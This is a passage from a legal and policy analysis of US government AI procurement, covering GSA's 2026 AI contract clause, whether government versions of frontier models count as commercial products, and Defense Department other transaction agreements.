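The draft also banned foreign AI systems and barred companies from training models on government data. It required companies to make "commercial efforts" to follow the "unbiased AI principles," which call for truthful and politically neutral answers. The principles come from a July 2025 executive order that tells agencies to buy only models that follow them. The buyer and seller could agree to change some paragraphs for an individual order, including the one on the license, but not the one on government evaluations and suspension.

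Sellers objected most to the draft clause taking precedence over their own terms. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* argues that the draft reversed the usual practice of respecting commercial licenses as far as possible. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* concludes that the requirements as a whole heavily favored the government.

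GSA accepted comments until April 3 and told companies that it would consider them but not respond formally (GSA, 2026). It then left the clause out of Refresh 31.

### The June draft and the fight over precedence

GSA tried again on June 17 with a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The agency scheduled listening sessions, invited comments until August 3, and left open whether it would adopt the clause by deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

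The new draft covered only large language models (LLMs) that processed government data. PSC (2026), a trade group for federal contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower license and its protection of contractors' intellectual property. GSA also replaced the flat ban on foreign AI with risk-based screening. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors gained protection for trade secrets, a cap on some costs, and a chance to fix violations before GSA terminated a contract for cause.

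GSA kept the precedence term, however. The standard commercial clause ranks the documents in a contract to determine which one controls if two conflict. The schedule of supplies and services ranks first, and the seller's license ranks lower. GSA's draft treated the AI clause as part of that schedule, so the clause ranked above the license.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explain why this troubled companies that sell other firms' models. The clause would override the contract between the agency and the reseller, but it could not change the reseller's contract with the developer. For example, the draft required the contractor to certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the LLM to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition argued that developers do not usually share this information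 with customers, so a reseller could break its promise through no fault of its own.

The Coalition proposed three changes. GSA would limit the precedence term to provisions on the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. Contractors would only have to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to get information and commitments from developers. A safe harbor would protect contractors from liability if a developer refused to cooperate.

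It is fair to give resellers some protection of this kind. But a complete safe harbor would let a developer defeat the clause by refusing to help, and nobody would be liable.

The draft's flow-down also extended through the entire supply chain, to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). PSC called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that uses its model and may not know that the company's customer is an agency.

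BSA, a software trade group, objected to the government's plan to judge models with its own undisclosed tests and wanted it to use widely available methods instead. Sellers can reasonably ask to know the standard they have to meet. But it is harder to train a model to pass a secret test, which is one reason a government that cared about safety might want to keep some of its tests private.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. Four civil society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the unbiased AI principles.

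### What GSA changed

GSA added the final clause to an existing deviation memorandum on September 28. Contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it in new solicitations from October 19. The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases of products with an LLM as a material feature, if it handles government data |
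| Conflict with the seller's terms | The clause controls | The clause controls | The clause controls |
| Companies below the prime contractor | The prime answers for every AI provider it uses | Flow-down according to a company's role | Flow-down to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | The same principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
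| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs in some cases | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Many of these changes favored industry. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes Nvidia's comment that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the new flow-down rule largely works that way. GSA also softened several duties by requiring only reasonable or best efforts.

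But GSA kept the precedence term and strengthened its right to suspend use. The June draft had exempted an LLM embedded in a "common commercial product," such as a word processor, much as the White House's purchasing memos do. The Coalition asked GSA to widen this exemption to all commercial products with built-in AI, but the final clause instead expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.

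### What the final clause requires

According to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature, and if government data goes into or comes out of the LLM. Otherwise the clause is "self-deleting," meaning it has no effect even though its text is in the contract. For example, the clause normally has no effect if a consulting firm uses a chatbot only on its internal systems.

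When the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting company policies, terms of service and online agreements that a user accepts by clicking. Terms that do not conflict presumably remain in force.

Several of its requirements concern the model's behavior:

- The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors that it chooses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that it can test the system as its own employees use it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the necessary tools.
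- The contractor must give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and any harm the company found.
- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside it for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version.
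- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause.

The seven-day notice period begins when a problem is discovered, so it gives agencies no advance warning. If a developer releases an update on the first of the month and discovers on the twentieth that the model has become easier to misuse, the period begins on the twentieth. A reseller may learn of the problem even later, because it depends on the developer to report it.

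A reseller also has little control over when a developer retires a model. When that happens, Zava notes, the reseller has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can.

The flow-down rule covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM for the purchase. GSA defines a subcontractor as any supplier, distributor, vendor or other firm in the chain that handles government data in connection with the contract. This broad definition solves one problem with the example testing clause, which covered only a direct subcontract with the developer. If NIH bought a chatbot through GovPlace and Amazon, the GSA clause could pass from GovPlace to Amazon and then to the company that ran the chatbot.

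The rule can still fail to cover the developer. If Carahsoft sells access to ChatGPT and federal employees' prompts go to OpenAI, OpenAI handles government data and the clause should reach it. If Amazon runs another company's model on its own servers and never sends the prompts to the developer, the clause would probably not extend past Amazon. That limit is sensible for data protection, because a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it makes less sense for safety, because the developer knows most about how it trained and tested the model.

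The clause's only exception for open models covers its requirements on foreign origin and control. Contractors do not have to pass these requirements down for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). The exception does not cover models with only public weights.

### The legal footing

The GSA AI clause is a class deviation from GSA's agency supplement, the GSAR. Congress did not require it, and the FAR contains no such clause. Koses (2026) set out the legal framework in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* in January, before GSA added the AI clause to the same memorandum. As in the FAR overhaul, formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow.

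Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, issued the memorandum to carry out Trump's order on cutting procurement rules. The memorandum still allows new language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires, so GSA could write a long new clause during a deregulatory campaign.

GSA's AI clause fits the rule that lets contracting officers use an additional clause in commercial purchases if their agency's supplement directs it. The clause is harder to justify under section 3307, the statute that limits government clauses in commercial contracts. Its duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity can be based on the 2025 executive order, but terms based only on an OMB memorandum or GSA's own policy would have to match customary commercial practice as far as practicable.

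Some of the clause's terms probably match common commercial practice. Many business customers already receive a promise that the supplier will not train models on their data, and a customer who pays by usage can stop using a model at any time. Private counterparts are harder to find for undisclosed government tests or for a clause that automatically overrides the supplier's license. The Coalition told GSA that the June draft still departed from common commercial practice, and most of its main complaint about precedence also applies to the final clause.

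A company that wanted to bid for a new contract containing the clause could file a protest like the one in *CGI Federal*. GSA would have a better answer than CMS had in that case, because GSA's supplement directs contracting officers to use the clause and GSA consulted the industry twice. But the statute would still bind GSA, and neither a deviation nor a comment period can change it.

According to Koses's memorandum, GSA's supplement, the GSAR, also may not require a certification from a contractor unless a separate procurement statute allows it. The March draft would have made companies certify that they had deleted government data, while the final clause requires written documentation of the deletion. GSA may have changed this for other reasons, but the same rule would apply to a clause requiring companies to certify that they followed a safety framework.

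### Entry into the Schedule

Under GSA's rules, a contracting officer may add the new clause to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration," which means giving the company something of value in return.

GSA updates the Schedule's terms for new sellers through a refresh and asks existing sellers to accept the same terms through a mass modification. JD Supra's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* explains that this lets GSA keep terms consistent across contracts of different ages. GSA planned to include the AI clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026. Public sources do not make clear whether GSA kept to that date.

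Sellers may not yet have had to decide whether to accept Refresh 34. PilieroMazza's *GSA MAS Refresh 31* told companies to be ready to accept that earlier modification within 60 days. If GSA issued Refresh 34 on schedule and allowed the same time, sellers would have until January 5, 2027.

By early December, no leading AI company appears to have said publicly whether it had accepted the clause. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Microsoft declined to comment after GSA released the final text, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to questions. The Alliance for Digital Innovation saw "many improvements" but said several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

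Anthropic's new OneGov agreement is the best indirect evidence so far. GSA announced it on October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, as Wilkinson reported. The clause evidently did not stop Anthropic from offering agencies a two-year discount. But agencies buy Claude through a reseller's existing Schedule contract, which would not contain the clause until GSA and the reseller added it. So Anthropic may have agreed to the price before anyone asked it to accept the clause's terms. OpenAI's deal is even weaker evidence because it began on October 1, before the clause took effect.

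### How close it comes to an AI safety clause

GSA's clause took effect about seven and a half months after the first public draft. GSA needed no new statute, even though the clause applies to commercial products and overrides sellers' own terms. A determined agency can therefore impose a government-specific condition on AI sales. It is still unclear whether sellers will accept the clause and whether it would survive a protest.

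The clause itself does much less than the example testing clause would:

| Example testing clause | Closest term in the GSA AI clause | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor tests for dangerous capabilities before delivery | The government may assess the model's safety | The contractor has no duty to test before release |
| The contractor summarizes its methods and results | The contractor describes a harmful change and how it evaluated it | The duty arises only after certain changes |
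| The contractor reports serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The contractor reports material violations of the clause within 72 hours | An incident need not violate the clause |
| The clause flows down to the developer | The clause flows down to AI subcontractors that handle government data | Some developers never handle the data |

The assessment right has the most potential. The government could test for itself whether models help with cyber or biological attacks, and suspend any that did badly. Agencies now pay by usage, so the threat of suspension would matter to developers. But the clause does not require these tests or set a passing score.

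Officials could use the same broad wording for political purposes. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she supported evaluating models for bias but did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though much less than the drafts had. A safety clause that let officials test for anything would raise the same suspicion, so its supporters would do well to name the dangers they have in mind.

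The clause still requires contractors to provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, but it does not require them to maintain a safety framework. GSA had an executive order supporting the documentation requirement but none supporting a safety framework requirement. A president who wanted a safety clause could issue one, and GSA could add the requirement to its existing contract clause.

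Such a duty would apply only to purchases made through GSA's contracts. According to Alston Privacy, GSA intended the clause for the Schedule and its other government-wide contracts, which many agencies use. The clause would not automatically apply when an agency signed its own contract with a cloud provider, or when the Defense Department signed an OT. If HHS made its planned short-term award directly to Anthropic outside GSA's contracts, the award would not include the clause unless HHS added it.

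## Whether government versions of frontier models count as commercial products

The lists of inapplicable laws and the limit on extra clauses protect a seller only when an agency buys a commercial product or service. Several developers now offer models made for the government, including some that no private customer can buy. If one of these models did not count as commercial, an agency could add an AI safety clause to the contract much more easily. Most probably count as commercial, because the legal definition is broad. Agencies may also treat some purchases as commercial even when the product is not.

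### The definitions

Section 103 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* gives several ways for a product to be commercial. Four of them matter most for AI:

- The product is "of a type" that the public or private organizations customarily use for nongovernmental purposes, and the seller has sold, leased or licensed it to the general public, or offered to.
- It evolved from such a product "through advances in technology or performance" and will reach the commercial market in time for the government's delivery date.
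- It would pass one of those two tests except for modifications "of a type customarily available in the commercial marketplace."
- It would pass one of those two tests except for "minor modifications made to meet Federal Government requirements."

The words "of a type" let an agency compare kinds of product, so it does not have to find a private company that uses a chatbot for the same work. But they apply only to how people use the product, and the seller must still have sold or offered the product itself to the general public. An offer is enough even if nobody has bought the product. A developer that gives only a few vetted companies access to a model might not meet this condition.

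The second test covers models that have not been released yet. Suppose an agency signs a contract in January for a model that the developer will release to all its customers in March and deliver to the agency in April. The model counts as commercial under this test. It would not qualify if the developer planned to offer it only to the government.

Modifications that private customers can normally get can be any size. Modifications made specially for the government must be minor. Under the FAR definition, set out in a 2021 Federal Register rule, a minor modification does not "significantly alter the nongovernmental function or essential physical characteristics" of the item. Officials also compare the value and size of the change with those of the final product, but no particular percentage determines whether a change is minor.

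Section 103a defines commercial services separately. Unless they support a commercial product, services must be of a type that companies sell competitively and in substantial quantities. The sales must be at catalog or market prices, for specific tasks or outcomes, and under standard commercial terms. The definition has no paragraph on modifications, so an altered service has to qualify under the words "of a type."

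As with the rules on software licenses, it is unclear whether a hosted chatbot counts as a product or a service. Only a product can be a COTS item. In 2021 two commenters asked officials to include commercial services in the COTS definition, but officials refused because Congress had not changed it. A hosted chatbot that counted as a service would therefore not qualify for the exemptions for COTS items, though it would still qualify for those for commercial services.

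### What the developers sell

ChatGPT Gov differs from the public ChatGPT mainly in where it runs. An agency installs it in its own Microsoft Azure cloud, which makes it easier to meet strict security rules, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov*. OpenAI's normal usage policies apply to it. OpenAI also sells access to its models through Amazon's government cloud, which it lists as meeting FedRAMP's high standard and Impact Level 5, a Defense Department standard for sensitive unclassified data.

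In September 2026 the Pentagon announced ChatGPT Mil, which also handles data at Impact Level 5. The service keeps the department's data in its own environment and does not use it for training. In its press release, quoted by Fortune (2026), the department promised "a familiar commercial experience" that was "tailored to warfighter needs." A lawyer could use the first phrase to argue that the product is commercial and the second to argue that it isn't.

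Google sells Gemini for Government as a package of its Gemini models and other AI tools on its accredited commercial cloud. Grok for Government is less clearly defined. It covers xAI's ordinary products, and GSA (2025) describes an upgrade path to subscriptions that meet FedRAMP and Defense Department standards. But xAI also offers some customers custom models for national security and science, and says it will build versions for "specific mission sets." An agency that orders Grok for Government could therefore be buying either a commercial product or a custom model.

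Claude Gov is the government version furthest from a public product. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models "built exclusively" for national security customers, who use them in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that they can run in top secret settings. The models refuse less often when handling classified information, and they are better at reading intelligence documents and at languages important to national security. Anthropic says it gave them the same safety testing as its other models, but it did not explain how it trained them.

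### Four cases

The law is clearest when an agency buys the same model that is sold commercially, hosted on accredited servers. The model remains a commercial product, or a commercial service if the agency buys only access, even if the developer spends a great deal on accreditation. Moving ChatGPT to a secure cloud does not change what it does, and banks and hospitals also pay for private hosting and tighter security.

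The same model with different usage rules is nearly as clear a case, because usage rules are part of the license and the definition of a commercial product doesn't mention license terms. If the developer also changes the filters that block certain requests, it has modified the product, but business customers can often get similar adjustments. The argument is slightly harder to make for a service, because the definition of a commercial service refers to standard commercial terms. But the test is whether companies sell that type of service on such terms, so one unusual license should not matter much.

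A model fine-tuned for classified work is a closer case. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Developers fine-tune models for private customers with confidential data, so an agency could call it a customary modification. A skeptic would describe the change more narrowly, as training the model to refuse fewer requests involving classified material, which no private customer orders.

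The agency could then argue that the modification was minor. If the developer spent $500 million on the original model and $5 million on the fine-tuning, the modification would have cost only 1% as much as the original, and the model would still read, summarize and write. If the fine-tuning instead turned a general assistant into a system for choosing military targets, the agency would have difficulty arguing that the model's nongovernmental function was much the same.

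Claude Gov is probably a commercial product if Anthropic made it by fine-tuning a public Claude model. The definition expressly allows modified products, so the description "custom-built" in Anthropic's publicity does not rule this out. The same reasoning would apply to the prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data" that Anthropic planned under its 2025 defense agreement, if the Defense Department later bought them under an ordinary contract. No court appears to have applied the definition to a fine-tuned model.

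A model trained from scratch for one agency would usually not be commercial. If the Navy paid a developer to train a new model on classified sonar recordings, the developer could not offer it to the public, and it would not be a modified version of a public model. To classify the training itself as a commercial *service*, the Navy would have to show that companies sell such training competitively and in substantial quantities, which would be difficult for a frontier-scale model.

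Section 103 also treats as commercial any product that a company developed entirely with its own money and sold competitively, in substantial quantities, to several state, local or foreign governments. A model for police or public health departments could qualify this way, but not one that only one federal agency had bought.

### Who decides

The contracting officer decides whether a model is a commercial product, so two agencies can disagree about the same model. In the Defense Department, the officer must put the decision in writing for purchases above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* also requires approval from one level higher when the officer relies on a modification, on a public offer without sales, or on the definition of services sold at market prices. A large purchase of Claude Gov would probably need that approval,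 as would one of ordinary hosted ChatGPT if it counted as a service.

Before deciding, the officer searches the department's Commercial Item Database for earlier decisions about the same item. The officer can also get help from a specialist group at the Defense Contract Management Agency, or ask that group to decide. The new decision goes into the database within 30 days of the contract award.

An earlier decision that an item is commercial is hard to undo. Even without a database entry, evidence that any part of the department bought the item under commercial procedures generally counts as a determination that it is commercial. An officer who disagrees must ask the head of the contracting activity for a review, and the head has 30 days to confirm the earlier treatment or reject it in writing. Officers may follow an earlier decision that an item is *not* commercial, but do not have to.

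If one defense office bought a government version of Grok as a commercial product, other offices would normally have to treat it as one too, which favors developers. It is less clear how long such a decision would last, because the department identifies items by part number or stock number. That works well for a bolt but not for a model that the developer replaces every few months.

### When agencies can skip the definition

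Several statutes let agencies use commercial procedures without deciding whether the product is commercial. One covers supplies and services that help defend against, or recover from, a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. An agency could use it to buy a model that finds security flaws in its software, even if the developer trained the model for that agency alone.

That exception covers some of the uses that most worry supporters of safety testing. A model that finds flaws for defenders could also help attackers, and a biodefense model could pose similar risks. The Defense Department's limit for micro-purchases, which need no written clauses, also rises to $25,000 for such defensive work in the United States and $40,000 for some work abroad.

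The department must also treat as commercial anything it buys through a commercial solutions opening, a general invitation for companies to propose solutions to a problem the department describes. The rules that took effect in February 2026 allow these openings only for "innovative" solutions, though a new use of existing technology qualifies. Section 1823 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 removes the innovation requirement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA* (2026).

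The department may also treat products from nontraditional defense contractors as commercial. A purchase under any of these special statutes does not count as an earlier decision that the item itself is commercial.

### The preference for commercial products

An agency that wanted more freedom to write safety terms might prefer to order a custom model. Section 3453 of title 10, the Defense Department's version of the 1994 commercial preference, makes that difficult. The department must research the market and decide whether a commercial product could meet its needs as sold, with modifications, or with reasonable changes to the department's requirements.

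Section 1822 of the 2026 act strengthened the rule. The department may not buy a noncommercial product until the agency head determines that no suitable commercial or other existing product is available. According to PolicyRisk's *Preference for Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, the program manager must confirm this in a memorandum signed by the portfolio acquisition executive, a senior official in charge of a group of programs. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, writes that commercial buying has become the department's procedural starting point rather than just a preference. *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests* notes that the section also extends the preference to contractors and subcontractors, while the old version addressed only agency officials.

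A program manager might want a custom model because no commercial developer will accept the example testing clause. A developer could reply that its public model meets the department's needs and that the department should relax its testing requirement. As with any technical requirement, the manager could better defend the tests if they concerned the department's own use of the model.

### Who can enforce the preference

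The Federal Circuit's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) shows how a seller can use the preference. The Army wanted a new system for combining intelligence data. Palantir repeatedly told it that commercial software could do much of the work, and a study the Army had commissioned recommended starting with commercial components. In July 2015 the Army nevertheless concluded, with almost no explanation, that it could not buy the system as a commercial product. It then asked companies to bid on developing the system.

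Palantir lost a protest at GAO but won in the Court of Federal Claims, which barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the statute. The Federal Circuit agreed that the Army had failed to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs, but did not hold that the Army had to buy Palantir's product. Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, thought the ruling appeared to revive an old duty, though his title also raised the possibility that it was "much ado about nothing."

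The court acknowledged that the law did not then require the Army to document its determination, although the record had to be good enough for a judge to review. Congress has since required agencies to document their market research, and section 1822 adds the signed memorandum, so a future challenger like Palantir would have more documents to contest.

*Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025) limits who can bring such a case. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had hired CACI, a large contractor, for a project that included software to analyze images. Percipient.ai did not bid, but it later offered its product to CACI, which judged the product inferior to technology the agency already used. Percipient.ai sued two years after the award and argued that the agency had not made CACI prefer commercial products.

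The full Federal Circuit ruled against Percipient.ai by seven votes to four, based on the list of judges in Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinions & Orders* (2025). The court held that the usual limit on who can protest also applies to these claims, so a would-be subcontractor cannot sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*.

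Govini, a software company that had supported Percipient.ai, argued in its *Amicus Brief* (2025) that commercial sellers could no longer challenge agencies that let existing contractors slowly develop new software instead of buying commercial software. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) replied that Percipient.ai could have protested the original solicitation, as Palantir did, or joined another company's bid. That is true, but when a solicitation is issued, a small company may not know that a large contractor will later build a competing product.

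An AI developer in the same position would have to protest early. If an agency asked for bids on a custom model with strict testing terms, OpenAI could protest as a prospective bidder before the bidding deadline. But it probably could not sue if an existing contractor later decided to build its own model instead of using ChatGPT.

### What changes if commercial status is lost

If an agency buys a noncommercial model under an ordinary contract, most of the obstacles to a safety clause disappear:

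| Rule | Commercial purchase | Noncommercial purchase |
|---|---|---|
| New procurement law that does not mention commercial purchases | Exempt by default | Applies |
| FAR clause based on policy | Must carry out a law or order, or fit customary practice, as far as practicable | Applies if its prescription covers the contract |
| New defense-only clause | Needs a place on the section 1821 lists | Does not need a place on those lists |
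| Cost disclosure and accounting rules | Generally exempt | Can apply to large contracts |

Congress, the FAR Council or the agency still has to write the clause. But the example testing statute would apply without an override, and a developer could not object that private customers do not ask for testing. The developer itself would probably also have signed the contract, since an agency is unlikely to order a custom model through a reseller such as Carahsoft.

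A government version that differs from the public product can also lose COTS status while remaining commercial. A modified model bought by the Defense Department would therefore lose the COTS exemption from the department's cybersecurity certification clause. Congress could likewise apply a testing duty to modified models and exempt unmodified ones, but the duty would then not cover most of the chatbots that agencies buy.

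Many custom systems will contain a commercial model. If a defense contractor builds a noncommercial intelligence system around the public version of Claude, its agreement with Anthropic may still be a commercial subcontract. The department could put the testing clause in the main contract, but the limits on flow-down to commercial subcontracts could keep the clause from applying to Anthropic.

Developers also have financial reasons to keep commercial status. The 2026 act raised the thresholds for certified cost or pricing data from $2 million to $10 million and for the government's cost accounting standards from $2 million to $35 million, according to Mondaq's *FY26 NDAA*. A $200 million contract for a custom model would exceed both. A company that had never kept its books to government standards might refuse such a contract, regardless of its views on safety testing, or ask the department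 to use an OT instead.

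## How the Defense Department's other transaction authority works

The Defense Department can sign an OT only where a statute allows it. The main statutes cover research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype. They can cover even a chatbot that anyone can already buy, because the legal meaning of "prototype" is broad and leading AI companies can usually meet the other conditions.

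### Research, prototypes and production

Section 4021 of title 10 lets the department fund basic, applied and advanced research through OTs. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the department uses these agreements for research that could benefit both commercial companies and the government. The department could fund a study of model reliability this way, but a research OT would be poorly suited to providing its staff with a finished chatbot.

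Section 4022 covers prototypes. The project must be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or to improving its equipment and systems. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, it must also meet one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
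- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an OT.

GAO found that about 94% of the department's OT money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that cited significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. Participation can be significant if the contractor does much of the work or supplies a key new technology. A traditional contractor such as Lockheed Martin could therefore lead a project that qualifies for an OT agreement because a frontier developer supplies the model.

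Section 4022(f) lets the department give prototype participants a larger award for follow-on production without new competition, if it chose them competitively and they completed the prototype successfully. That award can be an ordinary FAR contract or another OT, and the department has no other way to sign a production OT.

Large agreements need approval from a senior official. The amounts include all options:

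| Agreement | Who decides in writing | What the official must find | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | An OT is essential to the prototype's success | None |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | An OT is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
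| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A service's acquisition executive or another senior official named in the statute | An OT is essential to critical national security objectives | When the department uses the authority |

The directors of DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, approve their own agencies' large prototypes.

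The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 did not change these thresholds. According to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, the act only corrected the spelling of a job title in section 4022. The previous year's act had made prototypes easier to approve by moving each decision to a lower level. Anthropic's $200 million agreement from 2025 would have needed a decision by the head of the contracting activity if the department expected to spend the full amount.

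### Why a very large company can be nontraditional

Under the U.S. Code's *Nontraditional defense contractor*, a company qualifies as nontraditional, whatever its size or age, if for at least a year before the department seeks offers it has not performed a defense contract or subcontract subject to the full cost accounting standards. These standards govern how a company assigns its costs to government work.

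The standards exempt commercial sales and fixed-price contracts that a company wins in price competition. A developer that sells the department only chatbot subscriptions and model usage at market prices will never be subject to them. GAO therefore lists Microsoft as a nontraditional defense contractor, although the company received $1.7 billion through defense OTs in four years.

The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) explains that the test for nontraditional status applies to each legal entity, not the whole corporate group. A developer could therefore sign a large cost-based contract through one subsidiary and keep nontraditional status in another. A company that loses the status can regain it a year after the disqualifying work ends. The article warns that new defense rules could count affiliates together.

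Congress kept this definition in the 2026 act, as RSM's *When nontraditional becomes strategic* notes, but made the status easier to keep and more valuable. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reports that the act raises the threshold for full coverage under the cost accounting standards from $50 million to $100 million. Section 1826 also exempts nontraditional contractors from certified cost or pricing data, the FAR's cost principles and the department's rules on business systems. The department can waive the exemption only if the head of the contracting activity justifies the waiver in writing and the department notifies Congress.

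Section 1826 applies to ordinary defense contracts as well as OTs, so a developer that dislikes government accounting now has less reason to insist on an OT. It still has some reason, because a large custom contract won without price competition could bring it under the full standards and end its nontraditional status.

### When a product already on sale can be a prototype

Under section 4022, a prototype can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes," so it does not have to be a new invention. The term also covers proofs of concept, agile software development, demonstrations of operational usefulness and tests of a business process.

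If the Army tested the public version of ChatGPT for planning supply convoys, the project could qualify as a pilot of commercial technology. Its use would be new, though the model itself would be unchanged. A trial of the same model for drafting purchase orders could qualify as a test of a business process.

The department reads the term broadly. *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026) describes a $100 million OT to test paying vendors only for the costs they eliminate. The department has also used some of its largest production OTs to buy commercial products with military modifications, according to GAO. One was for an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft adapted for soldiers. The Army valued that agreement at up to $21.9 billion before it reduced the program.

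The research and prototype requirements still limit what the department can buy under this authority. If it already knows that a chatbot works for office staff and just wants another year of subscriptions, it is hard to say what the project would test. In *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, treats these requirements as an obstacle to wider commercial buying and suggests that Congress expand the authority.

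Congress has considered letting the department award production OTs for proven technology without a prototype, as the proposed FoRGED Act would have done. According to Field, Congress dropped the expansion from the FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1831 of that act widens the department's authority to buy things for experiments, which is separate from its OT authority, according to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*. The House committee chairman's draft of the next defense bill, *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027*, again includes a section amending OT authority.

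### From solicitation to production

An invented example shows how a frontier model could move from a trial to wide use. Suppose the Army wants a model that helps mechanics find faults in helicopters:

1. The Army publishes a description of the problem and invites solutions. Ten companies send short papers, and three give presentations.
2. The Army chooses one developer. An agreements officer, who is authorized to sign OTs, works out the terms with the company. They can exchange draft wording as they go, which is harder in a competition under the FAR.
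3. They sign a one-year prototype OT for $80 million, which is too small to need special approval. It defines success as finding the right fault in 450 of 500 past repair cases and running on the Army's secure network at two bases.
4. The model passes, and the Army determines that the developer has completed the prototype successfully.
5. The Army awards the same developer a $300 million production OT to cover all its bases. The Army's acquisition executive makes the written determination and notifies Congress, but no other company can bid.

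The statute does not define successful completion, so much depends on the criteria in the agreement. If the Army included a test of whether the model leaks maintenance records, the developer would have a strong financial reason to pass it.

The Army could make the follow-on award even if its original request for proposals never mentioned one, so a rival that thought only $80 million was at stake might not compete. The lack of new competition is also a particular problem for frontier models, because the best model when the Army signs the prototype agreement may be well behind its rivals a year later.

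If the Army used a FAR contract for the larger production award, the contract would include any AI safety clause that applied to the purchase. With a production OT, the Army would have to negotiate safety terms itself.

The initial invitation could be a commercial solutions opening, a way to choose a company that can lead to either a FAR contract or an OT agreement. An OT still needs its own legal authority, normally section 4022. Neither result favors a new AI safety clause, because a FAR contract from an opening follows the rules for commercial purchases and an OT has no FAR clauses.

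The 2026 act also made openings a stronger route to larger awards. Nextgov/FCW reports that a company chosen through open competition in an opening can receive a follow-on production award without further competition. The department must still justify the award, according to Crowell & Moring.

### How much the department spends through OTs

The department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production OTs in fiscal year 2016. By 2024 the total was more than ten times as large. The figures below combine GAO's separate amounts for agreements with and without a consortium, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. They leave out research OTs:

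| Fiscal year | Prototype OTs | Production OTs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| 2022 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

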